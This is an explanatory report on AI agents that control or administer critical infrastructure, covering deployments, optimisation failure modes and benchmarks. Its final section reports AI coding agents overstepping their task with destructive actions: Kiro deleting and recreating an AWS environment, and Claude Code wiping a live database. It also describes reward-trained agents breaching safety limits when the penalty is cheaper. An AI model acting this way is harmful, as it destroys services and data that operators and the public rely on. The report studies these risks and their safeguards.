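# AI agents that run or administer critical infrastructure: how they could disrupt it, and the safeguards

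## How critical infrastructure is run and where AI agents enter it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose interruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. Computers have done much of the routine work in these systems for decades. More recently, some operators have begun to let machine-learning software choose settings that engineers used to fix in advance or staff used to choose by hand, and a few let the software apply those settings itself. This last kind of software is an AI agent, which uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools or control interfaces. An agent could interrupt a service while doing its assigned work, with no attacker involved. The likelihood of such an interruption and the ways to prevent it depend a good deal on where the agent runs in the operator's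 computer systems and what it is allowed to change there.

Those computers are of two kinds. Information technology (IT) handles business data such as bills, email and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) measures or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves, switches and signals. A wrong figure in a chlorine controller changes the amount of chlorine in the water, while one in a billing database produces a wrong bill, which the company can correct next month.

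The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This voluntary guidance is meant to give owners and operators practical information for bringing AI into OT safely and securely.

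### The path of one reading

Engineers commonly describe an operator's networks with the Purdue Model, which sorts devices into levels from 0 (the equipment itself) to 5 (the corporate network). In a wastewater plant, level 0 includes the blowers that push air into the basins, where bacteria need oxygen to break down organic pollution. With too little air the plant may breach its discharge limits, and too much wastes electricity. Aeration accounts for more than half of a typical plant's electricity use, according to *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026), a study of French plants.

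Suppose an oxygen sensor in one basin reads 1.5 milligrams per litre. The sensor and the blower both belong to level 0. The reading goes first to level 1, where a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment, compares it with a setpoint. The setpoint is the value the PLC has to maintain, say 2 milligrams per litre. Since 1.5 is too low, the PLC speeds up the blower, takes a new reading and compares again, all without human involvement.

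At level 2, a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, gathers readings from the local controllers and displays them on the operators' screens in the control room. It raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range and sends any new setpoint down to the PLC. Level 3 covers the whole site. A database called the historian stores the reading with years of earlier ones, and engineers use these records to plan maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks, where the reading appears only as part of a monthly energy figure or a report to the regulator.

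Readings travel up to the supervisory levels, which send commands back down. A faulty PLC disrupts the loop it controls, but a wrong setpoint from the supervisory levels can reach every basin on the site.

### Four kinds of software

Much of the software in a plant is fixed automation, which follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as speeding up the blower whenever oxygen falls below the setpoint. The same readings always produce the same command, which makes the rules easy to check but also crude. Abitbol and colleagues describe thresholds that engineers set when a plant entered service and rarely revised. The blowers routinely supply more air than the bacteria need, yet the plant can still fall short when a sudden load arrives.

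A predictive model learns from past records to estimate something nobody has measured yet, such as the pollution load over the next few hours or the chance that a bearing is about to fail. It does not change anything by itself. An optimiser searches for the settings that score best on a stated objective, such as lowest cost. It often contains predictive models, because scoring a setting requires an estimate of what that setting would do. The system in the French study forecasts the incoming load and the effect of rain, then picks the timing and intensity of aeration that minimise the electricity bill while keeping the treated water within its quality limits. Because it also sends those settings to the plant, it is an AI agent as well as an optimiser.

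A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and an LLM agent runs that model in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, issues a command or uses a software tool, and updates its memory. Unlike fixed automation, which can only follow a sequence of actions written in advance, an LLM agent can assemble a new one. Operators might want an agent for this reason, but it also makes the agent hard to check beforehand. Errors can build up from one pass to the next. CISA and its partners also point out that developers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, so the same inputs may not give the same answer twice.

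An LLM can also describe a physically impossible generating schedule as fluently as a possible one, because nothing in text prediction enforces the equations that govern the flow of power. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that the LLM plan and explain while established engineering software does the calculations. The grid agents it reviews are mostly research prototypes.

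The agencies' guidance includes a table that matches these technologies to the Purdue levels.

| Level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, which detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment faults |
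| 3 | Historians, site-wide supervision | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents for office and engineering workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data that the operator has exported from the OT network. This separation offers only limited reassurance, because software can affect levels other than the one it runs at. The French aeration system, for example, depends on a data connection to an outside company, and its output reaches the blowers.

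### Three grants of authority

The authority an operator gives the software matters at least as much as the technology inside it. Software that can only advise makes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to carry it out. Software that can act with approval prepares a command and executes it only after a person has accepted that particular action, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Software that acts alone executes commands without approval, though a person may still watch and intervene (a human on the loop) or may only read the log afterwards.

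Operators grant authority for particular actions, so the same product may act alone on one task and only advise on another. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of slides by an employee of K-water, South Korea's public water company, describes software that sets chemical doses by itself but only raises an alert when it detects a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft. A newer kind of model does not necessarily have more authority. K-water's dosing software uses fairly ordinary statistical learning, while a set of LLM agents at a Californian grid operator may only advise.

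### What is in operation

The best evidence for an AI system acting alone comes from French wastewater plants. Veolia, which operates them, uses software from the French start-up Purecontrol, and by July 2025 the software controlled aeration at more than 200 plants. It is allowed to change when and how hard the blowers run without human approval, but it does not run the rest of the plant. Abitbol and colleagues are academic economists, though they relied on company data. They compared electricity use with and without AI control across 164 plants and found that full AI control cut consumption by 5.4% without reducing the quality of the treated water.

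Their records also show that an AI "acting alone" may do so only part of the time. Once a plant had the system, the AI was in control 58% of the time on average. Of the hours when the AI was off, 46% were due to a lack of permission, which the plant's managers can withdraw, and 24% were due to Purecontrol's own staff taking over. The study attributes the rest to lost connections. During an interruption, the plant goes back to control by thresholds, which either its own automation or Purecontrol's staff set.

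K-water gives its software much wider control, and uses it to treat drinking water. Shin describes models that recalculate every one to five minutes and control all eight treatment processes, including opening inlet valves, injecting chlorine and ozone, and scheduling the filter basins. For the coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle, the software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity. A model then predicts the dose, and the plant injects it. Operators previously worked from laboratory tests and reference tables, and took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change.

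Outside visitors support part of this account. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders toured K-water's plant at Hwaseong, describes AI running the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration there. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal, although the plant still has 25 employees and operates in shifts. The evidence for wider use is weaker. K-water's web page *AI Water Treatment Plant* gives 43 plants as a target for the end of 2024, while Shin's slides present the 43 as established. Neither source reports how much of the time the software controls each plant. The slides also list "zero human error" among the benefits, but this is a slogan rather than a measurement.

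In telecommunications, an LLM agent already acts on a live network. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent is named after the radio access network (RAN), the antennas and related equipment that connect phones to the rest of the network. It consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini model. One searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events and estimates crowd sizes. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the extra traffic and recommends measures if they cannot. A further agent carries out those measures by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that the system triggered more than 100 such actions at Christmas markets in the month after its launch in November 2025. During the following Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five that reached peak load.

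These figures come from the company, and no outside evaluation supports them. It is also somewhat unclear how autonomous the agent is. BTW Media's trade report *Deutsche Telekom launches AI RAN Guardian Agent* says the agent executes "approved" recommendations, but doesn't make clear whether a person or other software approves them. The company says the agent "autonomously triggered" the actions, which suggests it acted alone.

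The Californian grid operator, California ISO, has been more cautious. It oversees reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission lines out of service. Analysts spend a total of about 40 hours a day reviewing them. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), by an executive of the vendor, OATI, reports that LLM agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, flag anomalies and answer questions about procedures. The agents can issue reports and alerts unprompted, but only the human reviewers can approve an outage. The account is promotional, but it reports a talk by a member of California ISO's staff, so the agents do seem to be in use. It covers only one operator and does not show that AI is limited to advice on other power grids.

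German railways similarly use AI to advise dispatchers, who make the decisions. DB InfraGO, which runs the national rail network, uses an assistant that combines optimisation with machine learning and recommends ways to resolve conflicts between trains, with new recommendations every minute. It covers four regions with dense traffic. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* states that the dispatcher or service controller makes the final decision and the safety check. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes a display that lets dispatchers of its S-Bahn commuter trains play a recommendation forward, like a video clip, and see its effect on traffic before they choose.

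Advice of this sort does not necessarily amount to control in practice, because operators may not accept every recommendation. At a wastewater plant in Tucson, Arizona, an advisory model for aeration ran from April 2022 to July 2024, and operators used its recommendations 65% of the time, according to *Development and Deployment of Data Driven Optimization Models*. Whatever their reasons for not using the rest, a system acting alone would have carried out its decisions without this human check.

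Many other announcements describe something short of live, autonomous control. Deutsche Telekom has designed and tested a successor called MINDR, which is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the whole network, but as of early 2026 it had not yet had a production release. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes planning tools to help PJM, the largest grid operator in North America, connect new power stations faster. A guest column in Water Online (2026) proposes an agent that would write a new oxygen setpoint straight to the PLC and leave a note for the manager to read later. The French system already does much the same, but it doesn't leave a note.

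RLCore sells a learning controller for water systems. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports a company representative as saying that the operator is always in control, because the world is not ready for a completely autonomous algorithm. He gives the example of a football game, when the operator knows that the load will rise and the agent does not. This is a vendor's assurance about its own product, but the example is a good one because the agent has no information beyond its data.

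### Two routes to disruption

One way an agent with this kind of access could interrupt a service is by sending a bad command to the physical process. If the aeration software sets the oxygen level too low, the PLC will hold it there, the bacteria will run short of oxygen, and the plant may discharge badly treated water even though every device worked correctly. An error in chlorine dosing at a drinking-water plant would reach the process in the same way, but there would be less time to correct it because people drink the water.

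An agent could also disrupt the service without access to a valve or a blower, by damaging the computer systems on which the service depends. An agent that administers servers might delete a database, apply a faulty update or change a network rule that cuts the control room off from the plant. The pumps would still work, but the operators could no longer monitor or control them. This is the more likely danger from LLM agents at levels 4 and 5, where the agencies' table places them, and it is easy to overlook when considering only whether the AI can control the machinery.

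In telecommunications the two routes are nearly the same, because the equipment that carries calls is largely computers and a configuration change directly affects the service. The RAN Guardian Agent adjusted five sites during Carnival. MINDR is intended to work across the radio network, the links behind it and the core that serves them all, so a single mistaken repair could affect far more customers.

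## How an agent that optimises a physical system can push it into failure

Operators let software choose the settings of physical equipment mainly to save money, but some evidence suggests it can also make the supply more secure. In a 2025 article, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the power grid. They estimated that using AI to adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings would more than double the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. In the model, using AI to move consumption to cheaper hours had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

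In the underlying study, *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) tested AI applications in PyPSA, a software model of a power system. They found that AI helped on the customer's side of the electricity meter but found no evidence that it helped on the grid's side, though they say the limits of their method may explain this. They catalogued the risks separately, so the 10% does not seem to subtract losses from any failure. The estimate is therefore better evidence for AI in buildings than for an agent that schedules power stations or switches lines. On the grid's side, the benefit may come more from forecasting. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that forecasts of demand spikes hours or days ahead let operators schedule reserves and avoid rolling blackouts.

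### Cost and constraints

An optimiser's task has a simple mathematical form. Let *u* stand for the settings it may choose, such as the output of each power station, and *x* for the resulting state of the system, such as the flow on each line. The optimiser then has to

minimise C(*x*, *u*), subject to g(*x*, *u*) = 0 and h(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0.

C is the cost. The equations g are the physical laws that connect settings to results, such as the requirement that the power entering a junction equals the power leaving it. The inequalities h are the operating limits. For a power line, h might be the flow minus the line's rating, and this difference must not exceed zero.

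Nothing outside C, g and h affects the answer, so an operator's own knowledge counts only if somebody has written it into the problem.

Many agents never solve this problem explicitly. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards. A limit on its behaviour may be only a deduction from that reward. An LLM agent may receive its objective and limits as written instructions, in which case a limit may be only a sentence in a prompt.

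### A missing constraint

Suppose a town needs 180 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, can import power at $20 per megawatt-hour, while local power stations charge $50. If *m* is the amount imported and *l* the amount generated locally, the optimiser has to minimise 20*m* + 50*l*, subject to *m* + *l* = 180. The lines share the imports equally, so it must also keep *m*/2 at or below 100. The cheapest solution is to import everything, which puts 90 MW on each line.

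This schedule breaks the single-failure (N-1) rule, which requires a power grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component. In the general form, the rule adds a set of limits for every component *k*: h(*x*ₖ, *u*) ≤ 0, where *x*ₖ is the state of the grid after *k* has failed. In the town, it adds only one limit, *m* ≤ 100, because either line may have to carry all the imports alone.

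| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 180 MW | 100 MW |
| Local generation | 0 MW | 80 MW |
| Cost per hour | $3,600 | $6,000 |
| Load on each line | 90 MW | 50 MW |
| Load on the remaining line after one trips | 180 MW | 100 MW |

The rule costs $2,400 an hour. An agent without it will look better in every hour that both lines work, and after 1,000 such hours it will have saved $2.4 million without overloading anything. If lightning then strikes one line, the protection equipment disconnects it and all 180 MW moves to the other line, which is then 80% above its rating and soon disconnects too. The town loses its whole supply unless the local power stations can start in time. With the rule in place, the same strike would not have interrupted the supply.

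An agent that learns from experience is unlikely to discover the rule by itself. If no line tripped during its training, every hour of heavy imports earned a good reward.

Common performance measures may not reveal the gap either. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) concerns agents that rearrange the connections in a grid. It measures an overload rate (the percentage of time steps in which at least one line exceeds its rating) and a similar rate for voltages outside their limits. The town's agent would have an overload rate of zero for all 1,000 hours, because the rate counts only overloads that happen and not those that would follow a failure, which are the concern of N-1.

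### Safety margin spent for savings

Even an agent that has the single-failure rule has a financial reason to import as much power as it can, because each extra megawatt replaces local power and saves the town $30 an hour. If the developer has written the limit as a penalty rather than an absolute bar, breaking it may be cheaper. With a penalty of $20 an hour for each megawatt above 100, importing all 180 MW costs $3,600 an hour plus $1,600 in penalties, which is still $800 less than obeying the rule. The penalty has to exceed $30 an hour per megawatt to keep imports at 100 MW.

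Penalties of this kind are normal in reinforcement learning. The reward in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* includes penalty terms, and a separate safety cost combines line and voltage violations into one smooth quantity. Smoothness helps the agent learn, because a slightly smaller violation earns a slightly better score. But the developer has to decide how heavily to penalise a violation, and if the penalty is too low, the agent can score higher by breaking a safety limit than by respecting it.

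An absolute limit prevents this, but it doesn't preserve the margins that people keep out of habit. The town's operators may have held imports at 90 MW for years, though the rule allowed 100 MW. An optimiser would raise imports to 100 MW and save $300 an hour. Suppose hot weather then lowers each line's safe capacity to 95 MW, and nobody updates the rating in the software. If one line failed, the remaining line could safely carry the old 90 MW but not the new 100 MW.

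Some margins are not worth keeping, and much of the surplus air in the French wastewater plants was probably waste. Optimisation can also create margin, as the larger reserves in RAND's cold week show. An operator can keep such reserves for emergencies or use them up to save money, and an agent whose only objective is to minimise cost will use them up.

### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

A correct limit is of little use if the measurements checked against it are wrong. Suppose the meter on the town's power imports has drifted and reads 5 MW low. When the agent holds the reading at the 100 MW limit, the town is actually importing 105 MW. If one line trips, the other is overloaded, even though the software's records show full compliance.

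The system can also drift as pumps wear, customers install solar panels, and the chemistry of a river changes. The estimates of a model trained on older records then get slightly worse each month, and no single reading may be strange enough to raise an alarm.

RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions during a natural disaster or another event that its training data represents poorly. Because such events are rare, a model may have few examples of the conditions in which a wrong setting does the most harm. Good average performance over an ordinary year is weak evidence of how the model will perform in those conditions.

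Al-Refai and colleagues recommend an approach from the ISO 21448 safety standard, in which developers define the conditions the system is supposed to work in, detect when it has left them, and hand over to a safe fallback. Detection is the difficult part, because a cold evening, weak wind and a line out for repair may each be familiar to the agent while the three together are new. An alarm that checks one reading at a time would miss the combination.

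### A valid command with an unchecked effect

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) uses "action blindness" to describe an agent that issues a properly formed command without accounting for its physical effect. The failure is real, but the term is not well settled. Although Rafy presents the term as common, the work cited for it is titled *Action boundary blindness*, and its subtitle is about agents that cannot tell where one action ends and another begins, which sounds like a different problem.

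Software that receives commands from an agent usually checks that the equipment exists, that any number is within the permitted range, and perhaps that the agent has permission to use the command. "Open line 2", which disconnects the line, would pass these checks however much power the town was importing, but its effect depends on that amount. At three in the morning, when imports might be only 60 MW, the command is harmless because line 1 can carry the whole load. At six in the evening, with imports at 100 MW, it leaves line 1 at its limit with no backup. If an agent had ignored N-1 and was importing 180 MW, the command would overload line 1 immediately.

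Opening a line can also cut part of the network off from the rest, which engineers call islanding. In Rafy's example, an attacker alters a work order so that it instructs an agent to clear a diagnostic code by opening a heavily loaded line. An honest mistake in the work order would have the same result. Rafy proposes simulating each command on a model of the grid before releasing it.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) uses Grid2Op, a grid simulator that sorts actions into four groups: correct, illegal, ambiguous and erroneous. The simulator can interpret and execute a correct action without trouble. An erroneous action leads to a state for which the simulator cannot calculate the flow of power. A correct action can still be unwise, because it may leave a line close to its limit.

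### Acting too late or too often

A correct command can do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. After one of the town's two lines trips, the other can carry 180 MW only briefly. An agent that recalculates every five minutes may order a cut in imports after the second line has disconnected. The same interval might be short enough for a large water basin, where conditions change slowly.

Al-Refai and colleagues list delayed observations among the conditions a robust agent has to handle. Delay is especially troublesome when an agent makes frequent corrections, because it may correct the same error twice. Suppose the town's imports have settled at 110 MW and the agent wants to reduce them to 100 MW. At each step, it changes imports by the difference between 100 MW and its latest reading. If the reading is current, the agent cuts 10 MW and stops.

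If the reading is always one step old, the agent overcorrects. It cuts imports from 110 to 100 MW, but the next reading still shows 110, so it cuts another 10 and imports fall to 90. When the low reading arrives, the agent raises imports, and the same delay makes it raise them too far. Imports run 110, 100, 90, 90, 100, 110 MW, and then the cycle repeats. Engineers call this oscillation. Each correction is right for the reading that prompted it, but imports never settle and repeatedly rise above the limit.

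The swings would die away if the agent corrected only half the gap each time, and grow if it corrected more than the full gap. Acting less forcefully or less often can make a system more stable, but it slows the response to a real emergency. Developers have to balance stability against speed for each process, and the right balance may change if a communications link becomes slower.

### Results from simulated grids

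Researchers have begun to test LLM agents on grid problems. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which an LLM plans how to fix violations of a network's operating limits, for example by opening a switch, adding a battery or cutting some customers' demand. Other agents run the plan on a simulated copy of the network and undo it if it doesn't help. They tested the system on three standard research models, the IEEE 30-bus, IEEE 69-bus and CIGRE medium-voltage networks. A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Some scenarios had more than a dozen simultaneous violations, and the most complex had 29.

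Grid-Agent cleared every violation in every scenario with four of the six language models, and succeeded 63% and 44% of the time with the two smallest. It checks for voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and disconnected buses, but not for breaches of the single-failure rule. A schedule in which the town imports 180 MW could therefore pass as healthy. Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage over traditional methods, but their experiments compare the language models only with one another, and they leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

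*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) leaves the power-flow calculations to established software, as Rojas and colleagues later recommended. One agent finds the cheapest schedule within the operating limits, and all the language models tested had a 100% success rate at this on the IEEE 118-bus network. Another agent simulates the loss of each line in turn to find the most dangerous one. Five of the six models reported a worst overload of 137%, and the sixth reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to check these figures against.

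GridMind can test for N-1, but it does this in a separate step, so a user who asks only for the cheapest schedule may not learn whether it could survive the loss of a line.

In one of the paper's sample runs, the solver reported that it had found a solution for the 118-bus network, but scheduled generation was 3,868 MW against a demand of 4,242 MW, a gap of about 374 MW, or nearly 9% of demand. The LLM pointed out the discrepancy and suggested causes, including a mismatch in how the software reports totals. This was useful advice for an engineer, but an agent with authority to act would need a firm rule to stop when it finds such a discrepancy, because the same answer also described the quality of the solution as good.

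GridDebugAgent, a more recent system that Rojas and colleagues built as a case study for their 2026 tutorial, tries to repair the violations that follow the loss of a component. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. It had less success than Grid-Agent, but the tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable. The repair rate fell from 61.5% on a 14-bus network to 46.2% on 30 buses and 23.1% on 57, which is worrying because real transmission networks can have thousands of buses.

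*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) compares seven newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 46 cases from the IEEE 118-bus network and 46 from the PEGASE 89-bus network. In each case, the power-flow calculation has no solution because the generators cannot supply enough reactive power, the part of electrical power that supports voltage. On a real grid, this shortage can lead to voltage collapse. The model can adjust generator voltages, transformers and voltage-support devices, one small step at a time. An earlier search had confirmed that every case could be solved in ten steps or fewer.

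Agents that could try out actions in the simulator generally did better than a chatbot that had to give its whole sequence of actions without feedback, which suggests that access to a physical model reduces action blindness. Teams of several agents cost more than a single agent and did not consistently beat it. The formal test for success leaves out line ratings and bus voltages, although Mansutti and colleagues report voltages separately, so a grid counted as restored could still be outside its operating limits. They ran each combination of model, set-up and case only once, so chance may have affected the results.

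How long these systems take also limits what they could safely control. Grid-Agent took under six seconds on average with its fastest model and over 16 seconds with the larger ones. GridMind's search for dangerous lines took between 25 and 93 seconds, which is quick for a planning study but could be too slow for responding to an overloaded line.

The risk of failure on a working grid could be higher or lower than these success rates suggest, because they measure only how often an agent solves problems that researchers chose, on a simplified network whose readings are usually accurate. The tests leave out how often such problems arise in service and whether an operator or the protection equipment would catch a bad command. They also involve one agent system at a time, though RAND has separately simulated a grid with several AI-equipped operators.

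### What conventional optimisers already prevent

Many power engineers would reply that this problem is old and largely solved. Conventional optimisers already enforce line ratings and voltage limits, and security-constrained versions also enforce the single-failure rule. On this view, an operator should never let an LLM invent a schedule when proven software can calculate one. Rojas and colleagues' experiment on electric-car charging supports this. An agent that called a conventional solver matched the best possible schedule, while an LLM working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered.

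The reply solves the problem of the missing constraint well, provided someone has entered the rule. Without the N-1 rule, a conventional optimiser would import 180 MW just as an AI agent would. But an engineer can read the conventional optimiser's list of constraints and notice that the rule is missing, which is much harder when an agent has learned its limits from rewards.

It also deals with action blindness for the commands the optimiser calculates, because the calculation includes their effect on power flow. It does not help if the agent can bypass the optimiser to send other commands, such as opening a line for maintenance.

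Firm limits only partly protect safety margins. A conventional optimiser will respect a firm limit of 100 MW, but it will also run the system right up to that limit, removing the 10 MW margin that operators used to keep.

Drift remains a problem, because a faulty meter or an outdated line rating corrupts a conventional calculation too. Conventional software does have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions, because it calculates from physical equations and does not need data from a similar day. Timing also remains a problem, because a schedule can satisfy every limit on paper and still arrive too late, or be part of a series of corrections that oscillates.

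Researchers want agents in addition to optimisers partly to handle cases where conventional methods struggle. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods can fail to find a solution on grids with many switches and other on-off devices, and that they cannot easily use an operator's informal knowledge. RestoreBench contains similar cases, in which the standard calculation fails and an engineer would normally have to search for a remedy by trial and error. An agent could be most useful here, but the operator would have no valid calculation of the grid's present state against which to judge the agent's first steps.

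## How an agent that administers computer systems can stop a service

Power, water and transport operators need staff to keep their servers, databases and networks running. Much of this work is reading text and typing commands, which suits an LLM agent well. A mistake in this work can stop a service even if no command goes to a pump or a power line.

### From ticket to live system

Suppose a regional electricity company uses a dispatch system to send repair crews to faults. A database holds the open faults, each crew's location and the lines that the control room has switched off so crews can work on them. One morning the dispatchers complain that their screen takes a minute to load, and the help desk opens a ticket.

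The company's agent reads the ticket and looks for a cause. It checks the server's logs, measures the free disk space and searches the maintenance notes for similar complaints. The disk is 96% full, and much of the data on it seems to be test data that a contractor left behind. The agent plans to delete that data, restart the database and check that the screen loads. It sends the commands with a credential, a digital key that determines what the sender may do. The server accepts the credential and carries out the commands, and the live system changes within seconds.

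If the agent's diagnosis is right, deleting the data restores the dispatchers' screen without waiting for an administrator. If the "test data" is really the list of switched-off lines, the dispatchers lose that list. The server allows the deletion in either case, because it checks only whether the credential permits it. Similarly, a command to open a power line can pass every check on its form and still overload the grid. But a control room can close the line again, while deleted data can be recovered only if somebody has kept a copy.

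### Inherited permissions and destructive repairs

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use the engineer's credential. The agent can then do anything the engineer can do, including things unrelated to the ticket. Engineers often hold wide permissions for rare emergencies and otherwise don't use them, out of caution or because they know what depends on each system. An agent gets the same permissions but may not have this knowledge. Under least privilege, the agent working on the slow screen could read the logs and empty one test folder, and the server would refuse anything else.

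Wide permissions matter most when the agent chooses a drastic repair. Software runs in an environment, meaning the servers, databases, settings and network connections it needs. Cloud engineers sometimes fix a faulty environment by deleting it and building a new one from a stored description. This can be sensible, since it may remove a fault that nobody has diagnosed. However, the service stops until the new environment works, and any data that existed only in the old one is lost.

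### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

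The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers did not need that approval. Several employees described another recent outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

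Amazon published a reply the next day that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise.

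| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon's account | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | Kiro, with the engineers' permission | AI tools were involved, by coincidence | No |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as the engineer | The engineer's role was too broad | No |
| Review | Nobody else had to approve | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | No |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Perhaps |
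| Cause | The agent's choice of repair | Access controls, "not AI" | Partly |
| Another outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS | Yes, as worded |

The two accounts are mostly compatible. An engineer had a role that was too broad, Kiro used it to delete the environment, and no second person had to approve the deletion. A narrower role would presumably have blocked the deletion, but even with the broad role, a less drastic repair would have done much less harm. The access controls and the agent's choice can therefore both be causes, and Amazon's explanation doesn't support its claim that the cause was "not AI".

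Amazon's better argument is that a person could have made the same mistake. That is true, but an operator deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often each would make it. The Decoder reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the company does not seem to have published figures. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a comparison that suggests AI tools do make more mistakes. CodeRabbit, a code review company, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written code as in the human-written code. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this finding, and it studied errors in code rather than in system administration, so the comparison does not settle whether agents make more mistakes than human administrators.

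The Decoder argues that the new safeguards weaken Amazon's claim of user error, because AWS introduced them only after the interruption. I find this unconvincing, since mandatory peer review is also a natural response to an engineer's mistake.

Neither account makes clear whether anybody approved the deletion. Since Kiro asks for authorisation by default, either someone had changed that setting or someone accepted the deletion when Kiro proposed it. The senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that someone had changed the setting. The difference matters for prevention because, if an engineer did accept the deletion, an approval step was already in place and failed.

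It is less clear whether a second outage affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", but The Decoder also reports that the company said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, though the employee who spoke of two production outages worked for AWS.

Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, is not critical infrastructure. Customers' servers and databases kept working during the 13-hour outage, and companies could check their spending the next day. But the case shows how an agent with an engineer's permissions can choose a repair that removes the service it was supposed to fix. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that a much larger AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat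 and Venmo, and that Amazon blamed it on a more ordinary cause, a bug in its automation software.

### Test systems that look like live ones

Engineers try out changes on a test system before making them on the live one. A good test system closely resembles the live one, often down to the names of its databases, so the only visible difference may be one word in an address or one setting on a laptop. An agent that gets this detail wrong can run a clean-up on the live system that would have been reasonable on the test system.

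Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Nolan reports that a small mistake in setting up his new laptop caused the automation to confuse real systems with ones that were safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it destroyed the live site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it both prepare and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

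Grigorev's case is among the better documented ones because he described it under his own name and gave an interview. He made the setup mistake, but a person who reviewed the list of deletions before running them might have recognised the live database.

A command that names the right location can still have effects elsewhere. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies of his live files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. The article relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than Grigorev's account. The mechanism is plausible,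 though, and a check of the folder's name alone would have missed it.

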